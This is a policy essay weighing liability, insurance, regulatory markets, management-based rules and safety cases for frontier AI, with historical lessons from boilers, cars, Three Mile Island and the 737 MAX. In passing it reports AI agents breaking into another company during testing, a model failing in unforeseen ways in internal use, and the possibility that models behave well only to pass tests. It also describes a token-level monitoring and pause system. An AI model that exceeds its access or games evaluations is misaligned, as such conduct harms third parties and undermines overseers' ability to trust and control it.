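Liability avoids the problem of estimating failure rates, because a court rules on a failure that has already happened. Whether liability prevents harm depends on how much the firm expects to pay.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this choice in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when firms know more than the regulator about their risks and the cost of reducing them, since a firm that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows. It also tends to be cheaper to administer, because courts hear only the cases brought to them, while a regulator has to supervise every firm. Regulation works better when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm was spread over many people, appeared years later or was hard to trace.

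These conditions conflict for frontier AI. Developers know far more than officials, which favours liability, but a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns. A plaintiff could also find it difficult to establish whether the model's developer, the supplier of its training data, the company that adapted it or the person who used it was responsible for the harm. Because models solve problems in unexpected ways, Coglianese and Crum expect plaintiffs to struggle where the law requires proof that the harm was foreseeable. Shavell concluded that society should generally use liability and regulation together.

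An example with invented figures shows how much limited assets can matter. A developer owns $100 million, and its system could cause a loss of $1 billion. For $5 million, the developer could cut the chance of that loss from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worth taking, because it reduces the expected loss by

(2% − 1%) × $1 billion = $10 million

But the developer can lose only the $100 million it has, a tenth of the harm. By its own reckoning, the precaution saves

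(2% − 1%) × $100 million = $1 million

Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion harm by one percentage point. A developer with $100 million in assets would skip it, even if it understood the danger perfectly and was certain that a court would hold it liable, because the precaution would reduce its expected losses by only $1 million. Raising the damages to $10 billion would make no difference, since the developer can't lose more than it has. For liability alone to make the precaution worthwhile, the developer would need at least $500 million in assets. A developer that could pay the whole $1 billion would also skip the precaution if it expected to escape a lawsuit more than half the time.

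Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, thinks American law relies far too much on this kind of enforcement after the event. In the Harvard Gazette's *Where better than universities?* (2026), she argues that regulatory systems should be in place "before we need them".

### Insurance, warning signs and private regulators

Supporters of outcome-based law can reply that the government should make developers insure against the harm they might cause. Suppose the developer in the example must buy insurance for the full $1 billion and the insurer charges the expected loss. The premium is $20 million without the precaution and $10 million with it. The developer therefore makes the right decision, spending $5 million to save $10 million, even though no rule requires the precaution.

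This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer took the precaution. Otherwise it has to charge careful and careless firms the same, and the incentive disappears. An insurer that can tell will probably do so by writing conditions into the policy and sending inspectors, so the developer will be following detailed rules written by a private company. The insurer also needs a reasonable estimate of the 2% and the 1%, which it can't get from a short record without disasters. And it needs enough capital to pay for a catastrophe, or its assets will limit the payout just as the developer's would have.

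Compulsory insurance could also keep small firms out of the market. Howard similarly objects to holding the makers of general-purpose tools liable, because he thinks only large companies with well-funded legal teams could bear that liability. However, a firm that can't afford to cover the harm it might do is the kind of firm that skips worthwhile precautions.

Regulators could instead set limits on precursors, the more frequent events that tend to come before a serious harm. For AI agents, a precursor might be an attempt to reach a computer without permission. If one attempt in 1,000 leads to a break-in, limiting break-ins to one per million tasks means limiting attempts to one per 1,000 tasks. A tester can check that limit with about 3,000 trials free of attempts, instead of 3 million free of break-ins.

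The benefit of limiting attempted break-ins depends entirely on the share that succeed. If a more capable agent raises that share from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the same number of attempts produces 100 times as many break-ins, and the developer still meets the limit. Firms may also learn to do well on the measure without reducing the danger. A regulator would have to keep checking the success rate, which is difficult when serious harms are rare, though staged break-ins would give some indication.

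In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a larger change. The government would set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company covered by the law would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete for clients by finding cheaper or better ways to meet the government's targets. Each private regulator would choose the methods and supervise its clients. The government would check the results and could withdraw the licence of a regulator that failed.

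The scheme gives someone other than the developer a reason to invent better methods of oversight, and specialist firms could pay for expertise that a ministry can't afford. Elected governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, a question AI bills already touch on when they define a catastrophe by a number of deaths or an amount of damage. But companies would choose their own regulators and might prefer lenient ones, so the government would have to spot a lax regulator before a disaster happened.

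Results alone would often be too sparse to distinguish strict regulators from lax ones. If a strict regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lax regulator's clients have a 5% chance, then after five years the strict regulator has about a 95% chance of a clean record and the lax one has about a 77% chance. To tell them apart sooner, the government would have to examine precursors to catastrophe and the regulators' methods.

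## The case for making developers manage and justify their own risks

If disasters are too rare to show which developers are careful, a regulator can look at how each developer works. Management-based rules are built on this idea. Some supporters want these rules for AI firms in general. Others want them mainly for frontier developers, and some would also require a developer to argue in writing, before training or releasing a system, that the system is safe enough.

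### Planning, testing and correcting

Coglianese and Crum argue that every regulation is a generalisation, so it works best on similar products that fail for well-understood reasons. AI systems differ in purpose, design and training data, and small changes in training can greatly alter a model's behaviour. Harm may come from the hardware, software, data, training or a combination of these. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep a list of more than 1,000 AI risks.

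Coglianese and Crum would therefore have each firm follow a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. The firm would write down what its system is for and how it could fail, and set routines that its engineers must follow to reduce those risks. It might also have to do red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. After release, it would collect reports of harm and revise the plan. Regulators could read the plan and the training records, and outside auditors could check them.

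Coglianese and Crum illustrate the value of an outside reviewer with a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving test car detected a woman crossing a dark road 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but the software failed to classify her consistently as a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. The backup driver was distracted. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. A prescriptive rule could also have required night tests, but its drafter would have had to think of them in advance for every company, while a reviewer would only have had to notice that one plan lacked them.

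A regulator would still have to decide which firms need such a system and how demanding it should be. Coglianese and Crum suggest asking whether the law would regulate a person doing the same task and what the worst outcome could be. At worst, a poor film recommender loses customers, while a delivery robot can run someone over. A firm whose model has already leaked sensitive information might have to monitor the model more often or get official approval for its plan.

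The law would also leave many technical choices to developers. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays may learn to rely on the timestamp in the corner of the image. Developers can try to correct this by training the model on records of where radiologists look, but this method is costly and doesn't always work. Coglianese and Crum would require developers to consider it and explain their decision, but not to use it. They would still allow exact rules where good practice is clear, as with the crisis-hotline message, as long as developers kept looking for other dangers.

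They acknowledge that firms may only "go through the motions" and propose auditing as the remedy. But they don't specify who the auditors should be or what the firm must show them, and the scheme depends heavily on both.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues limit their proposal to frontier developers. The law would begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and would include more specific rules as good practices emerged and officials gained expertise. Regulators could investigate and correct bad practice, and might even station staff permanently in developers' offices. Independent organisations would test models and check whether companies had followed their own policies.

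They decide how specific a requirement should be by asking how well experts understand the risk, whether anyone knows which behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters and how far the firm's interests match the public's. They apply these questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023 and reach quite different results for different practices.

Some supporters of this approach would state the duty to test models for dangerous abilities in fairly general terms. Testers have to draw out what a model can do by trying different prompts, giving it tools or training it further. The best method varies from model to model, and the developer's staff usually know the model best. The law could name the kinds of ability to test for and require independent testers, without prescribing a test protocol.

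Duties to report information could already be quite specific. Officials know roughly what they need, many companies publish summaries of their models, and a company may have commercial reasons to withhold other information. Rules on security against theft might have to be somewhat less specific. The right controls depend on technical details, but national security agencies know a great deal about spies and thieves, sometimes more than the companies do.

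### Have the assumptions held?

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their proposal and say that relying more on rules might be better if any of them is in doubt. Events in 2025 and 2026 support most of these assumptions, some only partly.

| Assumption | How it looks after 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change fast | Strongly supported |
| Many safety practices are immature | Supported, with exceptions |
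| Developers are best placed to invent safety measures | Supported for technical measures |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Supported, but favours neither design |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Supported, especially on information |
| Regulators can judge a developer's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Largely untested |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Supported for the largest |

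The best evidence that the risks are poorly understood comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes how the company let some of its staff use a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the pre-release tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. Requiring those tests by law would not have revealed the failures.

The record on safety practices is more mixed. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent". But at least one precaution now looks ready to become a rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models with no live internet access as the responsible approach, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Lawmakers could require this and set a date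 to review the rule. The rule would not be enough alone, because OpenAI also concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that developers shouldn't rely only on isolating their models.

Developers are clearly better placed than outsiders to invent technical safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that OpenAI expanded after the break-in. The system inspects a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces, and sends possible problems to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Outsiders could hardly build such a system without access to the model's internals.

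Outsiders have been more inventive about company policy. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, according to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Even when a developer invents a safeguard, the law can later require it. A 30-minute limit is as exact as a speed limit, and a regulator could apply it to other companies if it proved useful.

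Developers' weakened safety promises suggest that their incentives differ from the public's. OpenAI did keep its largest planned training run on hold in August 2026 while it gathered more evidence that its models behave as intended, but this was after its agents had broken into another company. OpenAI also says it wants mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A firm might ask for these because it cares about safety, because it wants its rivals to bear the same costs, or both. Schuett and colleagues admit that poor incentives don't settle the choice between principles and rules. A company that would twist a vague principle in its own favour might also look for loopholes in an exact rule.

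Regulators clearly lack information. For example, when OpenAI's long-task model failed during internal use, an outside regulator would probably have learned of the failures only if the company reported them. Regulators' expertise varies more, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that several governments have set up AI safety institutes to improve theirs.

The largest developers can bear some uncertainty. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security, and the company accepted significant costs and delays to its research. It also wrote one document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover both Californian and EU law. Smaller developers may find uncertainty harder to bear. METR counts twelve frontier safety policies, so the law might soon cover more than the handful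 of companies that Schuett and colleagues had in mind.

Much of the proposal depends on the assumption that regulators can judge developers' safety arguments better than they can write rules, and this assumption has the least evidence behind it. A reader can often find a flaw in an argument without being able to write a better one. But Anthropic's own experts couldn't say whether their biological test results meant that a model was dangerous. An official with the same results would face the same difficulty, whether writing a threshold or judging the company's.

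### How a safety case works

A safety case gives an official a specific argument to judge. The developer has to state what it is claiming, argue for the claim and supply evidence for each step, so it can't just hand over hundreds of test results without explaining why they show that the system is safe enough. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations and open to anyone with a free online account. The case is meant to show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more, because it isn't capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried. That argument divides into smaller claims that the model lacks particular abilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

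The evidence includes a search for possible risks, expert advice on which abilities would be dangerous, the developer's test results and a report from outside red-teamers. The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, as well as some further training. Once the model improves beyond that, the developer must write a new case.

The argument matters so much because trials could never directly show that the annual risk of such an event is below one in ten million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million years of operation without one. The developer instead has to infer what the model might cause from what it can do, and that inference may be wrong.

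Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the true risk of catastrophe is one in 1,000 per year. The mistake alone contributes

1% × 0.1% = 0.001%, or one in 100,000 per year

A reviewer who is 99% sure of the argument still has a 1% doubt, which is 100 times the permitted risk, so they can't conclude that the model meets the target. Early safety cases will probably need looser claims, and Buhl and colleagues expect them to begin with qualitative goals or limits on particular abilities.

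Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer can also no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that ability. The developer must then argue that its controls would stop the model from causing harm, or that the model reliably wouldn't use the ability harmfully. Buhl and colleagues say that no well-established methods yet exist for supporting such arguments. Ordinary tests may mislead because a model might behave well to pass them.

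*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes to make an AI agent honest by training it through debate. Its argument depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debating, being good at debating means it is mostly honest, it will stay about as honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The paper identifies open research problems that must be solved before the argument is compelling. A regulator couldn't approve a system on this basis, but it could see exactly why not, which would be harder to see from good test scores alone.

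OpenAI has moved towards this approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges as models become more capable.

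The change in timing is useful. Buhl and colleagues focus on the decision to release a model, though they say a safety case could also inform the decision to train one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own tests, so a safety case written only for public release could have come too late.

### When a safety case is better than an exact rule

Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases to precise rules under six conditions:

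- experts have little confidence about which exact actions would reduce the risk enough
- rules are slow and difficult to change once adopted
- developers have much better information and expertise than regulators
- the activity could cause great harm
- the law covers only a few developers
- those developers can afford the cost and the legal uncertainty

They think frontier AI probably meets most of these conditions. They are less sure how large the danger is, which experts disagree about, and whether the number of developers will stay small. Software that screens job applicants would meet far fewer of the conditions, since it has many suppliers, some of them small.

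Even for frontier AI, Buhl and colleagues would let regulators add precise rules for better-understood dangers. Regulators could also use safety cases to learn which safeguards work. Once several developers had justified the same safeguard for models of a certain ability, the regulator could require it for later models at that level, while still requiring safety cases for the newest ones. This would be a sensible way to move from broad principles to detailed rules, as long as the older safeguards still worked on the later models.

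### Who marks the developer's work?

The main objection is that the developer chooses the argument, runs most of the tests and decides which results to emphasise, while the regulator may be unable to assess the case. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that some safety engineers think safety cases give false assurance, because good ones are very hard to write and review. A weak case may pass because the decision depends on judgment. The documents may also be long, technical and partly secret, so the public can't easily tell whether the regulator is doing its job.

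The problem is worse without an outside regulator. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These checks could catch honest mistakes, but OpenAI and its foundation still make the final judgment.

Repeated attempts would make a weak reviewer weaker still. Suppose a reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting the flaw in an unsafe system's case, and the developer may rewrite a rejected case and submit it twice more. If the three reviews are independent, the chance that the system eventually passes is

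1 − 0.6<sup>3</sup> ≈ 78%

Real reviews wouldn't be independent of each other, since a competent regulator would remember why it had rejected earlier versions. It would need to keep those versions and ask what had changed in the system as well as in the argument.

Supporters reply that developers need not set their own safety standard. In other industries, the regulator usually decides how safe a system must be, and the developer has to show that it meets that standard. The regulator can repeat selected tests, bring in independent experts, and reject a case that leaves an important claim unsupported. It can also publish guidance and explain its decisions. OpenAI has called for international standards that would supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Such standards could help a regulator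 compare different developers' cases, but they would be of little use if the developers themselves set them low.

Supporters can also point out that exact rules need expert officials too. A regulator that can't judge an argument about containing an agent is unlikely to write a good rule about containing one. This is a fair reply, but anyone can read a bad rule and criticise it, whereas a bad decision to accept a confidential safety case may stay hidden until something goes wrong.

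The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* says that choosing any regulatory design depends on whether the regulator and the firms have the capacity to carry it out. The regulator needs the skill and resources to secure compliance, which for management-based rules means auditing plans and inspecting what firms do, and the firms must be able to meet their obligations. If either lacks this capacity and the government can't create it, the committee warns that the design may not suit the circumstances and may be ineffective.

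Where those capacities exist, the committee thinks management-based rules may be desirable for risks specific to each operation. It also thinks data on near misses may help regulators see whether their rules have any effect, and help firms judge their own risk programmes. For AI, such data could include alerts from a developer's monitoring system.

The preconditions affect the proposals differently. Frontier developers have the money and engineers to run a serious risk programme, so the main doubt about Schuett and colleagues' proposal concerns the regulator. Coglianese and Crum would include firms that merely use AI, many of which have nobody who could carry out a proper risk analysis. A restaurant that lets a chatbot answer questions about allergens would probably do better with a short, exact rule.

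Schuett and colleagues want governments to build up regulators' expertise urgently, but a legislature can pass a broad principle much faster than an agency can hire people who understand frontier models. Until it has hired them, developers would largely decide for themselves what the principle requires.

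## Whether dangers can be foreseen: boilers, cars, reactors and aircraft

An agency with plenty of expert staff can still fail to foresee an accident. Critics of detailed rules for AI expect this to happen often, and older industries offer some evidence. American engineers and officials made boilers and cars much safer with quite specific requirements. But a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and a Boeing airliner both failed badly despite extensive rules.

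### Steam boilers

Steam boilers drove factories, trains and ships in the 19th century, and they often burst. A small group of engineers founded the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) in 1880. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports 159 explosions that year. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) puts the US total between 1880 and 1890 at over 2,000, or roughly four a week. Inspections were haphazard, and operators regularly turned up the pressure.

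In March 1905, an old boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, soon after the factory put it back into temporary service. The boiler flew up through three floors and the roof and knocked over a water tower, which brought the building down. Burning coals and broken gas lines then set fire to the wreckage. The disaster killed 58 people and injured 117. As ASME's *140 Years and Counting* recounts, Massachusetts responded by appointing a five-man board, which published boiler rules in 1908. ASME formed its own committee in 1911 and published a code in 1915, which most US states and Canadian provinces later made law.

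Invention & Technology's *Safety* describes the code as the first comprehensive standard for designing, building, inspecting and testing boilers. Much of it was prescriptive in the strict sense. It set requirements for the steel, the riveted joints and the safety valves, and it gave a formula for the highest pressure at which a boiler could run:

maximum pressure = (strength of the steel × thickness of the plate × efficiency of the joint) ÷ (radius of the drum × safety factor)

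A joint's efficiency is its strength as a percentage of the solid plate's. The safety factor for new boilers was 5, so a boiler could run at no more than a fifth of the pressure that should burst it. For example, a drum with a radius of 30 inches, made from half-inch plate that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, with a joint efficiency of 80%, should burst at about 730 pounds per square inch. The code would allow about 147.

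Writing this formula required little foresight. Engineers had decades of wreckage to examine, and they knew how much stress a steel plate could take. The large safety factor also protected against some causes of failure that nobody had identified, because a flaw that halved the boiler's strength would still leave the working pressure well below the bursting point.

Boiler explosions are now rare in the United States, although modern boilers run at much higher pressures. The code's contribution to this improvement is less clear, because insurers had been inspecting boilers since the 1860s, steel was getting better, and electric motors were replacing steam engines in factories. The best test would compare explosions per boiler between states that adopted the code early and states that adopted it late. Raw counts from before and after 1915 would not separate the code's effect from the effects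 of the other changes.

### Cars

The evidence on cars is much better, because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has studied its own standards since 1975. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane 2015), written for the agency, estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. The annual figure rose from 115 to 27,621.

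Kahane's estimate rests on separate evaluations of each technology. For each one, NHTSA's analysts compared models built just before they received it with the same models built just after, and calculated how much it reduced deaths in the relevant kinds of crash. Kahane then worked backwards from actual deaths. Suppose 381 drivers wearing seat belts died in a certain type of frontal crash, in cars that had air bags and steering columns designed to absorb energy. Air bags reduce deaths in such crashes by 25.3%, belts by 42% and the steering columns by 12.1%. Removing them one at a time gives

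381 ÷ (1 − 0.253) ≈ 510 deaths without air bags

510 ÷ (1 − 0.42) ≈ 879 deaths without belts either

879 ÷ (1 − 0.121) ≈ 1,000 deaths without any of the three

Without the technologies, there would therefore have been an estimated 619 more deaths than the 381 recorded. Kahane applied this method to every fatal case and found that the risk of death in the average vehicle on the road in 2012 was 56% lower than in the average vehicle in 1960, given the same driver, road and medical care.

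Many of these standards are narrow performance tests, though most people would call them detailed rules. A door must resist a set amount of crushing, a fuel system must survive a rear impact, and a windscreen must stay attached in a crash. The manufacturer can choose which beams, tanks and glue to use to pass the tests. In the National Academies' terms, these are micro-ends commands.

Electronic stability control shows how a regulator can write such a rule without predicting a new technology. The system detects that a car is about to lose its grip, then brakes individual wheels or cuts engine power to keep it on course. Manufacturers were already selling cars with it by 2002, so NHTSA could study real crashes before it issued a standard in 2007. All new cars and light trucks had the system by 2012. The standard requires both the equipment and a level of performance. In the test, a machine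 steers the car sharply one way and then the other at 50 miles per hour. One second after the steering stops, the car must be turning at no more than 35% of its peak rate.

NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) estimates that the system saved 896 lives in 2011 and 1,949 in 2015, and more than 7,000 over the five years. A rise was to be expected as newer cars replaced older ones, because only about a fifth of the vehicles on the road had the system in 2012. For that year, the study estimates 1,225 lives saved. Kahane's earlier estimate is 1,362, partly because he also counts motorcyclists whom the cars avoided hitting.

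### Would cars have become safer anyway?

Kahane's estimate of 613,501 lives saved includes those saved by equipment that makers fitted before a standard required it, and by improvements that no standard ever required, so he doesn't claim that regulation alone saved all these people. For example, makers had generally improved their door locks in the 1960s before the government adopted the industry's own standards. In Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*, the head of that car-testing organisation credits both regulation and safety information for buyers.

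To measure a rule's effect, researchers have to estimate how many cars would have had the feature without it. If a feature saves 1,000 lives a year when every car has it, and 70% of cars would have had it anyway, the rule saves about 300. Nobody can observe that 70%, and the share of cars that had the feature before the rule took effect is a poor guide to it, because some makers install equipment early when they expect a rule.

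Seat belts offer a cleaner test of whether law can prevent deaths. They account for more than half of the lives saved in Kahane's total, but millions of people didn't buckle them until states began to require it. The estimated number of lives saved by all the technologies then rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988. Carmakers weren't responsible for most of that increase, since the belts had already been in cars for years. This is strong evidence that law can prevent deaths, though these laws applied to drivers and passengers, not carmakers.

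The economist Sam Peltzman raised a deeper objection in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that people accept some danger in exchange for getting somewhere faster. If a law makes crashes less deadly, drivers will take more risks, and some of the extra harm will fall on pedestrians. Peltzman used death rates from before the federal standards to predict what would have happened without them. He concluded that the standards had not reduced total road deaths, because the drop in deaths inside cars was offset by a rise in deaths outside them.

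Kahane's method can't fully answer this objection. If safer cars led to more crashes, he would count a driver who survived one of the extra crashes as a life saved. However, his figures make a complete offset unlikely. He divides the fall in the death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks into a part due to vehicle technology and a part due to everything else, including how people drive. Between 1983 and 2012, the vehicle part of the index fell from 87 to 44. If drivers had cancelled that gain, their behaviour alone would have nearly doubled the other part, which instead fell from 51 to 43. For that to have happened, better roads, better medicine, less drunk driving and changes in who drives would have had to cut the risk by about 57% in those years.

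A partial offset is still possible, and the index does not cover pedestrians. Peltzman could also easily have missed the effect of vehicle technology, because his data ended in 1972. Kahane estimates that this technology was then preventing only about 5% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred in cars and light trucks, compared with 56% in 2012.

### Three Mile Island

Nuclear regulators had no such supply of accidents to learn from, so they had to imagine them. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Backup pumps started, but valves that nobody had reopened after maintenance blocked their water. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut itself down as intended. The relief valve should have closed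 within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.

A light on the control panel went out, which meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps then started to replace the lost water. A gauge showed the water level rising in one tank, and the operators had learned in training never to let it fill up, so they cut back the emergency water while the reactor was still losing coolant. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages. The leak continued for over two hours, and about half of the reactor's core melted, although little radiation escaped from the plant.

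In *The Need for Change* (1979), a commission appointed by President Carter and chaired by John Kemeny criticised the industry and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for equating compliance with safety. The regulations had become so complex that companies and officials spent immense effort showing that a plant met them. The commission thought that rules on this scale could make plants less safe by drawing attention away from the dangers.

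The commission also found that regulators had concentrated on large, sudden breaks in the cooling pipes because they assumed that a plant able to survive those could survive anything smaller. In a large break, safety equipment has to act quickly and automatically. The small leak at Three Mile Island developed slowly, which gave the operators time to make things worse. According to Time's *Energy*, the commission found that their training met the regulator's requirements but was "shallow" and inadequate for the accident. However, the company that ran the plant had also broken some rules, for which the regulator proposed the maximum fine of $155,000.

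The danger had been partly foreseen. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the leak in time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could uncover a reactor's core, but nobody with the power to write a rule acted on the warning, and no new instructions reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

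### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both crashes involved flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS was meant to compensate by adjusting the tail to push the nose down.

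MCAS read the wing's angle to the oncoming air from a single sensor at a time. When that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, the software pushed it down. The pilots could stop the movement with switches on their controls, but this also reset the software, which then pushed the nose down again. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2021) lists the dependence on one sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in the conclusion to its review of the aircraft.

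Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and later adapted it for low speeds as well. Christopher Hart chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, in which experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined how the 737 MAX was approved. Hart (2019) told the US Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* that MCAS had evolved from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

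*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, describes several assumptions that failed. Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots who felt heavy forces on the controls would immediately correct the setting of the tail. The pilots in the two crashes did not. They also faced several alarms at once, and according to Aerospace America, Boeing had not tested the combined effect of these alarms on pilots before the aircraft entered service. Boeing had removed the description of MCAS from the draft operating manual, so the FAA board that decided what training pilots needed did not fully understand the system. The day before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew had the same fault and kept control of the aircraft, so the assumption about pilots held for some crews.

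The reviewers' most useful finding was that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, but the rule did not cover the interaction between the angle sensors and MCAS that was behind both crashes. The rule allows a maker to update an approved aircraft without making the whole aircraft meet every current requirement. Boeing and the FAA had to examine whatever was changing and any area that the change affected. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside that examination, even though they affected MCAS. The reviewers recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the rule, a small amendment that would have brought the sensors in.

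They also concluded more generally that when systems interact in unforeseeable ways, "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety". Some of the Boeing engineers they interviewed concentrated on meeting individual requirements without necessarily understanding the safety reasons for them. The Kemeny Commission had found much the same attitude in the nuclear industry 40 years earlier.

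The review questioned how Boeing had complied with requirements on flight guidance, the flight manual and stall tests. It also found the paperwork so fragmented that it was difficult to tell whether the flight controls fully complied. A rule on cockpit design applied only to parts of the aircraft, although the official record implied that it applied to the whole. The review therefore did not go as far as the common claim that the MAX met every rule and crashed anyway. The Democratic majority blamed faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, found it "mind-boggling"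 that Boeing and the FAA had both judged the certification compliant.

The case is also weaker evidence against prescriptive rules than it first appears. Much of the failure lay in Boeing's analysis of what could go wrong, which its staff did not consistently update as MCAS grew more powerful. A management-based rule would rely on the same kind of analysis. An exact rule might have done better, such as one forbidding any software from repeatedly moving the tail based on readings from a single sensor. Aviation's rules as a whole also have an excellent record. In 2019, the world averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

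### Are some accidents impossible to foresee?

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had written a paper for the Kemeny Commission, turned the lessons of Three Mile Island into a general theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He asked whether a system has interactive complexity, meaning that its parts can interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. He also asked whether it has tight coupling, meaning that one event leads to the next so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to step in.

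A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can foresee how it might fail. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff usually have time to correct a mistake. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that in such a system several small failures will eventually combine into a disaster, however good the equipment and the staff. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. Safety devices may even add to the danger, since each one creates new ways for parts to interact.

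This would trouble anyone drafting rules because there are so many combinations of parts to check. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. An engineer who spent one minute on each would need about four working years for the pairs and nearly 1,400 for the groups of three.

In *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001), Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, argued that the theory did not fit even the accident that inspired it, because the events at Davis-Besse had given a clear warning that better management would have passed on. He also objected that Perrow's terms are too vague to measure. If nobody can say in advance how complex or tightly coupled a system is, people may call it complex and tightly coupled only after it fails, and then no accident could count against the theory.

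Hopkins is persuasive about Three Mile Island, and his argument also applies to the MAX, because any aviation engineer would recognise reliance on a single sensor as a weakness. But an accident looks easier to foresee once investigators have picked out the few warnings that mattered. Before it happens, a regulator has to find those warnings among many others that will not lead to an accident.

A single requirement can also protect against many chains of events, including some that nobody has listed, so a rule-writer doesn't need to examine 166 million combinations. For example, a rule can require that a panel show the actual position of a valve, or that a critical function survive the loss of one sensor. After Three Mile Island, US regulators required nuclear plants to directly indicate the position of relief valves. Perrow's warning still applies, because a second sensor can disagree with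 the first, and then the software or the pilot has to choose between them.

### What made boilers and cars easier

Rules for boilers and cars worked well partly because accidents were so common. With about 200 boiler explosions a year, chance alone would usually move the annual count by about 15, so the effect of a rule that halved the risk would be clear within a year or two. Regulators have much less accident data for aircraft. If a new type made 500,000 flights in its first years of service and was five times as dangerous as the average airliner, it would still have about a 40% chance of having no fatal crash in that time.

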